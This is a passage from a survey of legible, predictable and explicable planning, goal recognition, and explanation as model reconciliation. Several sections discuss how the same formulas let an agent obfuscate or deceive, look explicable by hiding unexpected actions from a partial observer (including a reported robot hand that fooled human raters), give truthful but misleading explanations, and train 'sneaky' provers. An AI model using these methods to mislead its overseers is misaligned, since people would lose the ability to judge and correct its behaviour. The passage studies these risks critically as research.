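E(π, M^R_h) ∝ max_π′ [ −D(π, π′, M^R_h) ],

where π′ ranges over the expected plans. The distance D can compare the actions in the two plans, or simply their costs in the person's model.

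For legibility, the standard formula comes from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They wrote it for continuous motion, and for a plan of T steps it becomes

legibility(π) = Σ_t f(t) · P(G* | first t actions) / Σ_t f(t).

G* is the true goal, and P is the probability the observer gives it after t actions. The weight f(t) = T − t makes early steps count for more. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer judges each candidate goal G by how efficient the behaviour would be if G were the goal:

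P(G | first t actions) ∝ exp(−[cost so far + V_G(now) − V_G(start)]) · P(G).

V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given place, so the bracketed term measures how big a detour the agent has made if it is heading for G. P(G) is the observer's prior probability for G.

Predictability is a count. If the agent has carried out the prefix π̄, and compl(π̄) is the set of ways the observer thinks it might finish, then

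predictability(π̄) ∝ 1 / |compl(π̄)|.

The grid below is small enough to work out all three scores by hand.

```
.  G  .  D  .
.  .  .  #  .
.  #  .  #  .
.  .  S  .  .
```

The robot starts at S and is going to G. It moves one square at a time, never enters a square twice and cannot cross the squares marked #. An observer who does not know the goal thinks G and D are equally likely. The robot can go up the middle in four steps, around the left side in six, or around the right side and through D in eight. The table applies to an observer who expects the robot to finish by a shortest route from wherever it is.

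| Route | Steps more than expected | Legibility score | Shortest ways to finish after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0 | 0.56 at best | 2 |
| Left | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Right | 4 | 0.15 | 1 |

The middle route is the most explicable, since it is as short as the observer expects. But its first two steps are equally good for reaching D, so the observer's probability for G stays at 0.5 until the third step. The left route is the most legible, because its first step adds two steps to the trip to G and four to the trip to D, which raises the probability of G to 1/(1 + e^−2), or 0.88, after that step. The right route is the most predictable, because after the first step an observer who knows the goal is G can foresee all seven remaining steps, though an observer who does not know the goal will think D more likely.

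Suppose the robot's arm sticks out too far for the gap above S. The person still expects the middle route, but the robot cannot take it under M^R. An explicable planner therefore needs both models. It searches the plans that work under M^R for one that is short and close to a plan expected under M^R_h. Here it would pick the left route, which is two steps longer than the route the person expects. The robot could also tell the person about the arm, which would change M^R_h but not the robot's plan.

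### Goal recognition as planning

The legibility score depends on a guess about what the observer will infer. Planning researchers had a general way to compute such inferences by 2010, when Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, treated goal recognition as planning in reverse. For each candidate goal G they run an ordinary planner twice. The first run finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observed actions O in the order they happened. The second finds c(G, ¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G without doing so. The difference between the two costs gives the odds of seeing O if G is the goal:

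P(O | G) / P(¬O | G) = exp(−β [c(G, O) − c(G, ¬O)]).

A higher β means the observer expects a more strictly rational agent. Bayes' rule then combines these odds with the prior probability of each goal to give P(G | O).

The planner needs no changes. Ramírez and Geffner give each observed action an extra effect, a new fluent that becomes true only if the previous observed action has already made its own fluent true. If they add the last fluent to the goal, the plan must include all the observed actions in order. If they add its negation instead, the plan cannot include them all in that order.

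Suppose an agent can move only up, down and sideways, and its three possible goals lie to the upper left, straight above and to the upper right. Its first move is up. This does not lengthen the trip to any of the three goals, so c(G, O) alone does not separate them. The second run shows that avoiding the move would lengthen only the trip to the goal straight above, so the method ranks that goal highest.

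Ramírez and Geffner's earlier version, from 2009, accepted a goal only if the observations fitted an optimal plan for it, so one wasted step was enough to rule out the true goal. Their example is an agent that wanders across an 11 × 11 grid with six possible goals, without taking a shortest path to any of them. The old method rejects all six goals, while the new one favours three at first, then two, and after eleven steps only the correct one.

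They tested it on six planning domains. With half of the agent's actions visible and an optimal planner, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely, but the calculations could be slow. In a block-stacking domain where the goal was to spell one of 20 words, each problem took nearly 24 minutes on average. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but ranked the true word among the most likely only 54 per cent of the time. The formula is also an approximation, because it uses only the best plan of each kind. If four equally good plans reach a goal and one of them includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half.

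Dragan and Srinivasa's formula compares the agent's route with the best route overall, not with the best one that avoids the observations. They took the underlying idea from psychology's principle of rational action, which holds that people interpret behaviour as an efficient way of reaching some goal. Both methods assume that the observer knows what each action costs the agent.

### Testing legible motion on people

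Dragan and Srinivasa used their formula to generate motion as well as to score it. Their method starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to make it more legible. When a robot hand reaches for the right-hand object of two, the path bulges to the right. Nobody programmed in this exaggeration, which animators also use.

In their first experiment, which combined work from the 2013 paper, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the efficient ones, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the choice of path explained about 2 per cent of the variation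 in scores.

Other participants imagined the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The efficient path got higher ratings for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. So Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object. All five gave different answers, so each had, in effect, a different M^R_h. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would push against that object for support.

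The second experiment tested how far a path can be exaggerated before it becomes less legible. With two goals, the formula rewards bending the path away from the wrong one without limit. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a ceiling on the path's cost, and collected 297 usable responses to seven versions of the dot's path. Legibility rose with the ceiling up to a value of 40 and then levelled off. They had predicted that it would eventually fall, but it did not fall significantly even at 320, perhaps because most viewers of that path stopped the video almost at once. When 90 more people had to watch the first half of a path before answering, they were less confident at 320 than at 40, and more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object.

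*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reported that legible and predictable robot motion improved performance on a physical task shared with people, as well as people's trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion made robots seem safer, but says that the effect of legible motion on the quality of people's feedback was still largely unexplored.

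### From motion to task plans

Researchers brought legibility from robot arms into task planning around 2018, at first under the name "transparent planning". In motion planning, they can usually assume that people expect a fairly direct path, but it is much less obvious what people expect of a robot that delivers parcels or searches a building. Some researchers assumed that the observer's model was the same as the agent's. Others tried to learn the observer's model by asking people to label the actions in a plan with the subtasks they seemed to serve. Chakraborti and colleagues, whose own laboratory had used such labels, pointed out a weakness in this method, since people can say what an action is for without having expected it.

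Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* combines the legibility formula with goal recognition. An existing planner generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal. After every step of each plan, a goal recogniser estimates how likely an observer would think each candidate goal. The program then picks the plan whose average legibility, minus a penalty of γ per unit of cost, is highest. The plans and their costs come from the robot's own model, but the program computes legibility using the robot's estimate of the observer's model. In the paper's rescue example, the robot chooses its plan based on what a commander with an old map would infer. To stay clear of the other rooms, it drives over obstacles that the map does not show.

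They ran the program on ten problems in each of nine standard domains. The figures below compare the chosen plan with the optimal one, for an observer who sees every action.

| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08× | 3.21× | 1.43× | 1.17× |
| Block stacking | 2.44× | 6.24× | 1.24× | 2.54× |
| Grid with keys | 1.03× | 1.35× | 1.00× | 1.22× |
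| Intrusion detection | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× |

Without the penalty, the planner exaggerates as the robot arm did. In logistics and block stacking, it can repeat loops of actions that keep raising its legibility score, so the plan may be six times as long as necessary. In other domains, the planner could gain little or nothing. The scores all come from a simulated observer, and Persiani and Hellström left tests on people to future work. A person watching a robot stack and unstack the same blocks might conclude, as viewers of the extreme path did, that it was doing something else.

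### The same formulas with the aim reversed

An agent that can work out which behaviour reveals its goal can also work out how to hide it. In the taxonomy by Chakraborti and colleagues, a legible plan minimises the number of goals that fit what the observer has seen. Goal obfuscation maximises that number instead, and one version requires that at least k goals still fit the observations when the plan ends. Plan obfuscation likewise reverses predictability, by maximising the number of ways the agent could finish as far as the observer can tell.

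Deception goes further and makes a false goal look more likely than the true one. On the right-hand route in the grid, the observer gives the false goal, D, a probability of 0.88 for five steps, and the robot then drives through D to the true goal, G. Dragan's thesis extended the legibility formula to deceptive motion, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) still uses the 2013 formula to plan paths for several observers, each of whom may see only part of the route. Sreedharan and colleagues consider a similar problem in task planning, where a robot has to use the same actions to inform a teammate and keep an adversary uncertain.

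Obfuscation can fail if the adversary has a copy of the planner. The adversary could run it on each candidate goal and see which goal produces the observed behaviour. A secure planner therefore has to produce the same observations whichever candidate goal is real.

This research has legitimate uses, such as protecting the privacy of someone whose movements others can track. But a planner built to be legible also has most of what it needs to deceive an observer.

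### Looking as expected and hiding the rest

An agent can score well on explicability while doing things people don't expect, even when nobody sets out to deceive. The observer can only compare expectations with what is visible. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that if the observer sees only part of the plan, the agent can stay explicable by keeping its unexpected actions out of sight. OpenAI reported a similar case in machine learning in 2017. A simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements of video clips, had learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

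Full visibility does not completely solve the problem. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a plan can be explicable even when the observer is wrong about the goal, as long as the agent also achieves the goal the observer has in mind. A delivery robot that photographs every desk it passes would look normal if people already expected it to take that route and keep its camera on.

One reply is that explicability was never meant to be the only objective. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, let the agent choose between behaving as expected and explaining why it does not. It minimises

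|E| + α · |C(π, M^R) − C*|,

where |E| is the length of the explanation and C* is the cost of the best plan under M^R. When α is low, their rescue robot clears rubble from the route the commander expects and explains very little. When α is high, it takes the cheaper route and explains more. This gives the agent an honest alternative to acting out a false expectation. However, the formula treats explanation purely as a cost, so an agent that can satisfy the commander without one has no reason to give it.

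A better reply is to reward legibility instead, since a legible agent has to make the observer believe something true. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with an office robot that the floor manager thinks is delivering either coffee or mail. A path that suits both tasks is explicable, because the manager can explain it either way. If the robot is delivering coffee, its path is legible only if it suits coffee better than mail.

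Their observer can also suspect that none of the known explanations is right. They represent this suspicion as an extra model, M^0, under which the agent behaves at random, and define explicability as the total probability the observer gives to the other models. This captures the effect of the extreme paths on Dragan and Srinivasa's viewers. In the office example, a path that exaggerates too much becomes less legible because the manager suspects a malfunction instead of a coffee delivery.

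But M^0 also shows what is wrong with rewarding explicability. When M^R_h is mistaken, the person finds out by being surprised, and an explicable agent tries to prevent that surprise. Legibility helps only if the observer has thought of the real goal. If the robot is there to photograph desks, both "coffee" and "mail" are wrong, however clearly its path suggests one of them. The most direct protection is a view that the agent does not control. Chakraborti and colleagues mention an observer who can move to higher ground, but found that all the work they surveyed assumed a passive observer.

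### Legible text

In research on language models, "legibility" usually means something else. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, use it for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. They found that training a model on school maths problems and rewarding only correct answers could make its solutions harder to check.

Their remedy was a training game in which a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, is rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

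This measures how accurately a reader can judge a finished solution. The reader doesn't have to infer a hidden goal, and early clues earn no extra credit. A solution can be easy to check without revealing what the model is trying to achieve. A robot's path can also make its destination obvious without showing that the path is safe. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the word "legible" much as Kirchner and colleagues do. It calls a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, legible if a person can follow it.

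The language-model notion of legibility does not seem to come from the planning one. Kirchner and colleagues took their game from a 2021 paper by Anil and colleagues, which drew on interactive proofs, a topic in theoretical computer science where a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Dragan and Srinivasa borrowed the word "legible" from handwriting, so applying it to text uses it in its original sense.

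Both lines of work use a model of the observer. The verifier stands in for a person during training, as the goal-inference formula does during planning. The sneaky prover resembles a deceptive planner, but the verifier can learn from each solution that fools it. In legible planning, the observer model stays fixed while the agent optimises against it, which led the arm and the block-stacking planner to exaggerate.

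### An observer model for a learned policy

Legibility is easier to apply to a learned policy than the 1994 safety test is. The legibility formula depends on what the observer thinks each route costs, not on how the agent produced the route. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) can therefore apply the same score to paths generated by a neural network, and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026) still measures legibility this way, with path length as the cost.

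Costs are not essential either. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that share control with a person and have to respond at once, so they cannot plan a whole path in advance. It scores a single action a by

log P(a | θ*) − max_{θ ≠ θ*} log P(a | θ),

where θ* is the goal the robot thinks the user has, and P(a | θ) is the probability that a user pursuing goal θ would take that action. A negative score means that the action is more typical of some other goal. The formula needs only a list of goals and a probability for each action under each goal, and a network can learn the probabilities from examples.

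Those probabilities have to describe what people expect, so they can't come from the policy's own weights, which determine what the agent will do. The weights correspond to M^R and the observer model to M^R_h. *SLOT-V* (2022) learns an observer model for robot arms from data, whereas earlier researchers built theirs by hand. Such data are hard to collect. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that people asked what they expect may instead say what they would prefer, and that a model averaged over many people may not fit the person watching. HERB's five observers illustrate the difficulty.

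The list of goals is a bigger obstacle for language-model agents. A robot arm with two objects in front of it has two obvious goals, but an agent with access to someone's files and email could be pursuing almost any goal. An observer model for such an agent would need a list of goals that includes the ones people worry about, a probability for M^0 in case the list is incomplete, and an account of which commands and files the person sees.

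## Explanation as correcting the human's model of the agent

An explicable agent changes its plan to suit what people believe about it. An agent could instead keep its plan and change the belief. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines explanation in this way. It starts with a plan that is optimal in the robot's model, M^R, but not in M^R_h, the person's model of the robot. An explanation is a set of corrections to M^R_h that makes the plan optimal in that model too. The corrections have to be true only according to M^R, so if the robot is wrong about the world, its explanation passes the mistake on to the person.

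### Corrections as edits to a model

Chakraborti and colleagues write a planning model M as a set of statements, Γ(M). Each statement covers one detail, such as "the initial state contains f", "action a has precondition f", "action a adds f" or "action a costs 2". The possible corrections are the statements that appear in only one of the two models:

Γ(M^R) Δ Γ(M^R_h).

A correction either adds a missing statement to the person's model or removes a wrong one.

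Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan does not work there, and let C*_M be the cost of the best plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan and two models,

⟨π*, ⟨M^R, M^R_h⟩⟩, where C(π*, M^R) = C*_{M^R}.

If E is a set of corrections, the person's model after hearing them is M̂ = M^R_h + E. The explanation E is complete if

C(π*, M̂) = C*_M̂,

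which means that the person's corrected model contains no cheaper plan. The 2017 paper compares four kinds of explanation:

- A model patch lists every difference between the two models. It is always complete but can be very long.
- A plan patch lists only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. It is easy to compute, but it can leave out the reason why some other plan would fail.
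- A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that is complete.
- A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that is complete and stays complete whatever other true corrections the person hears later.

### Three routes through a damaged building

Suppose a robot has to reach a room in a damaged building while a commander follows its progress on an old map. Three routes lead to the room, with costs of 3, 5 and 8. Debris blocks the first two, so the robot takes the third. The map does not show the debris, so the commander expects the robot to take the lowest-cost route.

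The commander's map is missing two more facts. A wall has collapsed, which opens a new route with a cost of 6, but water now covers the floor behind the wall, and the robot cannot cross it.

| Corrections the commander has heard | Cheapest route on the corrected map |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Debris on the cost-3 route | 5 |
| Debris on the cost-5 route | 3 |
| Debris on both routes | 8 |
| Debris on both routes, collapsed wall | 6 |
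| Debris on both routes, water | 8 |
| All four facts | 8 |

The minimally complete explanation is that there is debris on both routes. If the commander then hears about the collapsed wall, this explanation stops working, because the robot seems to be ignoring a better route even though its plan is good. This happens although the news about the wall is true and brings the commander's map closer to the robot's.

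The minimally monotonic explanation therefore also includes the water. It can leave out the collapsed wall because the commander will not expect the robot to use the new route in either case. A plan patch would be empty because the commander is right about everything on the robot's own route.

The robot whose move action requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso has the same problem. Telling the person that move requires a tucked arm is enough to make ⟨tuck, move⟩ look optimal. But a person who later learns that move also requires a lowered torso will think the robot should tuck and crouch in two separate actions. A monotonic explanation has to state that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, and it has to include either of the two preconditions. A minimally monotonic explanation is therefore not always unique, and it may not contain the minimally complete one.

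### Searching the space of models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program searches through possible versions of the person's model:

1. Start with M^R_h and no corrections.
2. Run a planner on the current model. If no plan is cheaper than the robot's, stop and return the corrections made so far.
3. Otherwise, create a new model for each correction that could come next, and add these models to a queue.
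4. Take the model with the fewest corrections from the queue and return to step 2.

The search tests models with fewer corrections first, so the first set of corrections that works is also the smallest. The person's model of the building is missing four facts, which gives 16 possible models. The search tests one model with no corrections, four with one correction and at most six with two. To save time, it starts with corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person currently expects.

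The search for a minimally monotonic explanation instead starts with M^R and withdraws corrections, looking for the largest set that the robot can leave out without the plan ever looking suboptimal. If leaving out one set fails, the search can skip every larger set that contains it. In the building, leaving out either patch of debris or the water fails, so the robot can leave out only the collapsed wall, and the search finishes after testing five models.

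Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four problems from each of three standard domains. They created the person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

| Domain | Differences in total | Minimally complete: size | Time | Minimally monotonic: size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | 10 | 2–3 | 12–127 s | 3–5 | 305–1,101 s |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 13–105 s | 1–2 | 2,018–3,801 s |
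| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 71–100 s | 4–5 | 9–14 s |

In the block-stacking and rover domains, the person needed to hear about only a small part of what was wrong in their model of the agent. In the logistics domain, almost every difference between the two models mattered, so a minimal explanation was not much shorter than a full one.

The method scales badly because the search has to solve a planning problem for every model it considers. When the number of model differences in a block-stacking problem rose from three to ten, the slowest search went from 18 seconds to nearly two hours. A faster version replaces the optimality test with three quicker checks, such as whether the robot's plan works in the corrected model. On two logistics problems, it took about a third of the time but returned only three corrections, so its explanations must have been incomplete, because a complete one needed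 at least five.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* that the basic model reconciliation problem is Σ₂^p-complete, which puts it in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The program has to find a set of corrections under which no plan is better than the agent's, so it has to rule out every better plan for each set it considers. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) reports a logic-based method that is faster when explanations are long or the models differ a lot.

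Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) report in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most programs still use blind search. They translate the problem into a game that existing planners can solve. One player chooses the corrections and carries out the robot's plan, and the other tries to find a shorter plan or show that the robot's plan fails. If the second player cannot do either, the corrections are a valid explanation. They also proved that any difference in actions or goals can be rewritten as a difference in the initial state, so an example about a wrong map is more general than it looks.

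### Two studies with people

The 2017 paper did not test its explanations on people. A 2018 follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues), reports two studies in a simulated search-and-rescue task.

In the first study, 22 students played the robot. Each received 12 pairs of maps, one correct and one outdated, and marked corrections on the outdated map to convince a teammate that a route was valid and optimal. Twelve students had no other instructions and mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently produce such explanations, but may not unless they have a reason to be brief.

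Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added comparisons with specific alternative routes, while others left out facts a teammate could infer from seeing the robot succeed.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. Each judged whether the proposed routes on 12 maps were optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. On half the maps, the robot proposed its own optimal route, and anyone who asked received a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation, chosen at random. On the other half, it could propose a route closer to what the commander expected.

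The great majority of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the accuracy figures cover only people who asked for an explanation, so they do not show how much the explanations helped. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so participants who simply trusted the robot would also have answered correctly. However, most participants also answered correctly when a plan patch proved only that the route was workable, which suggests they were not simply trusting the robot.

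The study did not test monotonic explanations, which matter most when a robot explains one plan after another and a later explanation undermines an earlier one. It also did not test how well a robot can estimate what someone believes, because the researchers had given the participants their maps.

### Explaining the plan or changing it

The formula that trades explanation against changing the plan, with α as the weight on the plan's extra cost, also allows a balance: a short explanation and a somewhat more expected plan. The second study's averages show what each choice costs the robot:

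| Plan | Corrections | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable plan | 0 | 16 |

If these averages described a single map, the robot would choose the explicable plan when α was below about 0.13, its own optimal plan when α was above 0.5, and the balanced plan in between.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) gives the example of a Mars rover that can photograph a rock from where it stands, in one action. A Martian who has been spying on an older rover expects a six-action plan in which the rover first collects and reports soil and rock samples. Justifying the shorter plan can take up to six corrections to the Martian's model of the rover, so if the Martian is impatient, it may be easier for the rover to collect the samples.

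Choosing the plan and the explanation together also lets the robot pick the plan that is easiest to explain when several are equally good for it. Even at α = 0, the robot may have to explain something, because the plan the person expects may be impossible.

The formula counts only the robot's costs. In the study, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of checking a plan. They concluded that the formula should include that effort.

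### When the robot does not know what the person believes

So far, we have assumed that the robot has an exact copy of M^R_h. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, since nobody wants to spell out everything they believe. People may not even know that the robot is unaware of some object. There is also no reason to think that people's beliefs come as lists of preconditions and effects.

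The founders of the approach accept some of this. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) write that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for planning models). *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) says that the robot's estimate of M^R_h could also be a graph or a logic program. But these are explicit models too, and someone still has to obtain them.

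If the robot can narrow M^R_h down to a few possibilities, it can look for a conformant explanation, which works for all of them. For example, a robot that does not know whether the commander has heard about the debris would mention it. Such explanations can include a lot that the person already knows. The robot can instead ask questions first, though it may need to ask many. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot proposes an explanation, learns about the person's model from the reply and tries again. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) also builds an estimate during the conversation.

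A more radical solution is to do without M^R_h. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, trained a program to predict people's reactions instead. It takes one step of the robot's behaviour, from state s through action a to state s′, and a set of messages m that the person has read. It returns L = 1 if the person would find the step understandable and 0 if not. The robot then chooses the messages that minimise

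cost(m) + α Σ [1 − L(s, a, s′; m)],

where the sum covers every step the person saw.

The researchers tested this on 45 people recruited online, who watched a warehouse robot make an unexplained detour to a station. The robot's battery was full, but it was carrying a fragile box that needed inspection there. Participants watched eight runs, read one of seven messages after the first, and labelled the steps that puzzled them. The researchers dropped seven people who had found nothing odd in the first run. A simple decision tree trained on data from the other 38 predicted their labels with a cross-validation score of 0.935, though steps that nobody would question may account for some of that score.

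The decision tree also predicted that a single message would be enough, namely that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. The formal minimally complete explanation was longer because it also had to include the fact that the box was fragile, which people could work out for themselves.

This answers the objection that beliefs are not symbolic, because the program needs only people's reactions. It is a weaker answer to the objection that beliefs are unknown. All the participants had read the same facts about the robot and taken a short test on them, so the training data came from people who knew much the same things. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups and training a predictor for each, but the robot would still have to work out which group a new user belongs to.

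Replacing M^R_h with a prediction of people's reactions also changes what counts as success. The original search can only use statements from M^R, so it cannot make the person believe something the robot considers false. The learned predictor estimates only whether people will stop being puzzled, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the method does not require its messages to be true. Chakraborti and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that the robot could use their search to deceive if it were not restricted to true corrections.

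### Asking for a different plan

Another approach leaves the user's model alone and lets the user ask questions. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, developed it at King's College London, where the earlier rover demonstration had answered a question by replanning. A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?". Their program turns B into a constraint φ and adds it to the planning model Π, which gives a restricted model

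Π′ = Π × φ.

Every plan for Π′ is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the user sees the old and new plans side by side. The user can then add another constraint or go back and try a different one.

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of three planning tasks to find out what people ask. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", and about 90 per cent were contrastive questions about particular decisions. The most common type, with 75 examples, was why the plan included a certain action at all.

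The extra constraints rarely made planning much slower. In a test of 840 randomly generated questions, the median added time was under four seconds for every problem, though the planner failed to answer 86 questions within the time limit.

In their second study, 20 participants could question a warehouse plan. Half saw the old and new plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw them without highlighting. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without. This supports the highlighting, but it does not show that contrastive plans work better than other kinds of explanation, because both groups received them. Several participants also wanted to know the rules and reasons behind the plan.

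In the damaged building, the commander might ask why the robot does not take the cost-3 route. If the robot can clear debris, the new plan will include that action, and the commander will learn about the debris and the cost of clearing it. If it cannot, the restricted problem has no solution, and Krarup and colleagues left such cases to future work. A model reconciliation program can simply report the debris. Its explanation can also be shorter when the person asks about a specific alternative, because Sreedharan and colleagues require only that the robot's plan beat that alternative. The commander would then need to hear about only one blockage instead of two.

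Model reconciliation has the opposite weakness. If the person's model is already correct but the plan is too complicated to check, there is nothing to correct, so the explanation is empty. The theory assumes people can find the best plan in their own model. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by accepting plans within some margin of the best, but that does not help a person who cannot follow a long plan. A contrastive planner can help because it does the calculation for them.

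Krarup and colleagues also object to assuming that the robot's plan is optimal, because finding an optimal plan is undecidable for problems that involve time and numbers. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) raises the same objection for systems that mix discrete and continuous change. On the harder test problems, adding a random constraint often led the planner to a better plan than its original one. A user who doubts a plan may therefore be right, but basic model reconciliation corrects only the user.

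Their own method doesn't need an estimate of the user's model, but it does need a shared vocabulary, because the user can only ask about actions and facts that have names in the planner's formal language. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) uses language models to translate between users' questions and that formal language, while a planner still does the planning.

### Policies, rewards and the missing list of corrections

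Model reconciliation also works for Markov decision processes. Sreedharan and colleagues let the robot's model and the person's model differ in their transition probabilities, rewards, discount factors and starting states. A correction copies one of these parameters from the robot's model into the person's. If the robot has to explain a whole policy, the policy must be optimal in the corrected model, and the robot may have to justify what it would do in situations that almost never arise.

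Explaining only what the person saw is easier. For each observed sequence of steps τ, the corrected model must have an optimal policy π with

P(τ | π) > δ,

where δ is a small threshold, because people accept that unlikely things sometimes happen. Some behaviour has no complete explanation even so. If the warehouse robot slips many times in a row, it has just been unlucky.

The person may also be mistaken about what the agent values. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, studied this for planning problems in which the agent cannot observe the state fully. They write the reward as R(s, a) = φᵀβ(s, a), where β lists features that the user understands and φ gives their weights. When the user proposes a different action, the program looks for the weights closest to its own that would make the user's action at least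 as good:

minimise ‖φ_h − φ_a‖₁ subject to Q(b, a_h) ≥ Q(b, a_a), with Q calculated using φ_h.

Here φ_a holds the program's weights, and φ_h holds its estimate of the user's weights. The program chooses action a_a, the user chooses action a_h, and b is the program's belief about the current state.

In an example from Kraske and colleagues, a company has two repair workers and three customers with broken heating or cooling. The program sends both workers to the first customer, where a delay carries the largest penalty, and the user asks why one of them does not go to the second. The program estimates that the user gives the first customer's penalty only 0.68 of its proper weight, and tells the user so. Kraske and colleagues did not test this on people, and note that many different weights would fit a single proposed action.

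Alignment researchers use similar calculations to learn what a person wants so that the agent can pursue it. Here the program uses the estimate to correct the user's idea of the program's reward. Kraske and colleagues mention that the program could update its weights instead, but they don't explore this option.

All the reconciliation methods above depend on M^R. If the agent is a learned policy with no explicit model, the search fails at step 3, because the list of possible corrections is Γ(M^R) Δ Γ(M^R_h) and there is no Γ(M^R) to compare with the person's model. The test in step 2 can still run, because it uses only the person's model and the plan or behaviour in question. Despite its title, *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* removes only the need for an explicit M^R_h, and its messages still come from the robot's own model. Kraske's program also needs a model, because it uses planning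 to recalculate the value of each action under different weights.

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that when the agent's model is hard to read, a program could translate it into a simpler one that preserves whatever needs explaining. They regard LIME, a method that explains a classifier's individual decisions in terms of predefined features, as a special case in which the person's model is empty. An explanation produced this way can be wrong if the translation is inaccurate.

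Developers could also take the corrections from a description of the world instead of the agent's model. The search would still run, but a complete explanation might no longer give the agent's reasons. Suppose the robot in the damaged building is a trained network that takes the long route because it has learned to avoid dark corridors. Telling the commander about the debris on the other two routes would be truthful and would make the long route optimal on the corrected map, but the debris had nothing to do with the robot's choice. If someone cleared it, the commander would expect the robot to take the short route, but the robot would still take the long one if the short one was dark.

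## Assistance games: an agent that does not know its user's objective

The basic method for working out what people want from what they do is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour, while the inverse version starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In the Bayesian form, an observer gives each candidate reward R a prior probability P(R), and updates it after seeing a person take actions a_t in states s_t:

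P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) · Π_t π_R(a_t | s_t).

Here π_R is the policy of someone who wants to maximize R and usually picks good actions. This is much like goal recognition as planning, with rewards in place of goals.

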